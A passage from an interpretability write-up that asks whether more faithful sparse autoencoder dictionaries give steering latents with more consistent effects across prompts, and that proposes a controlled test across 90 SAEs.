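There is no obvious reason why a more faithful dictionary should have more consistent effects. With additive steering, the first-order effect on the logits is αJ(x)d, and the SAE supplies only the direction d. Ordinary SAE training uses the activations at one layer and ignores the blocks after it. Two models with identical activations at that layer but different later blocks would get the same dictionary, even if a latent's effect were consistent across contexts in only one of them.

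Jedryszek and Crook point to end-to-end training, which takes the later blocks into account by penalising differences between the model's original output and its output when it runs on the reconstruction. This would favour directions that affect the output, but not necessarily directions that have the same effect on every prompt, because the penalty applies to the whole reconstruction and not to edits of one latent.

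The available data are only suggestive. Duan's stability scores for Llama 3.1 8B were about 0.21 with either 32,000 or 128,000 latents, although a wider dictionary usually reconstructs better. Neither this comparison nor Hoang and colleagues' comparison of SAE designs varied only faithfulness.

The 90 SAEs would be well suited to a better test. Researchers could compare SAEs of the same design on the same model, choose latents for the same concepts in each, and steer on a varied set of prompts while keeping the error term. For each SAE, they could count the latents that steer successfully on at least 90% of prompts, and check whether this number rises as unexplained variance falls. They would need several training runs at each level of sparsity, because differences between runs could otherwise look like an effect of faithfulness.
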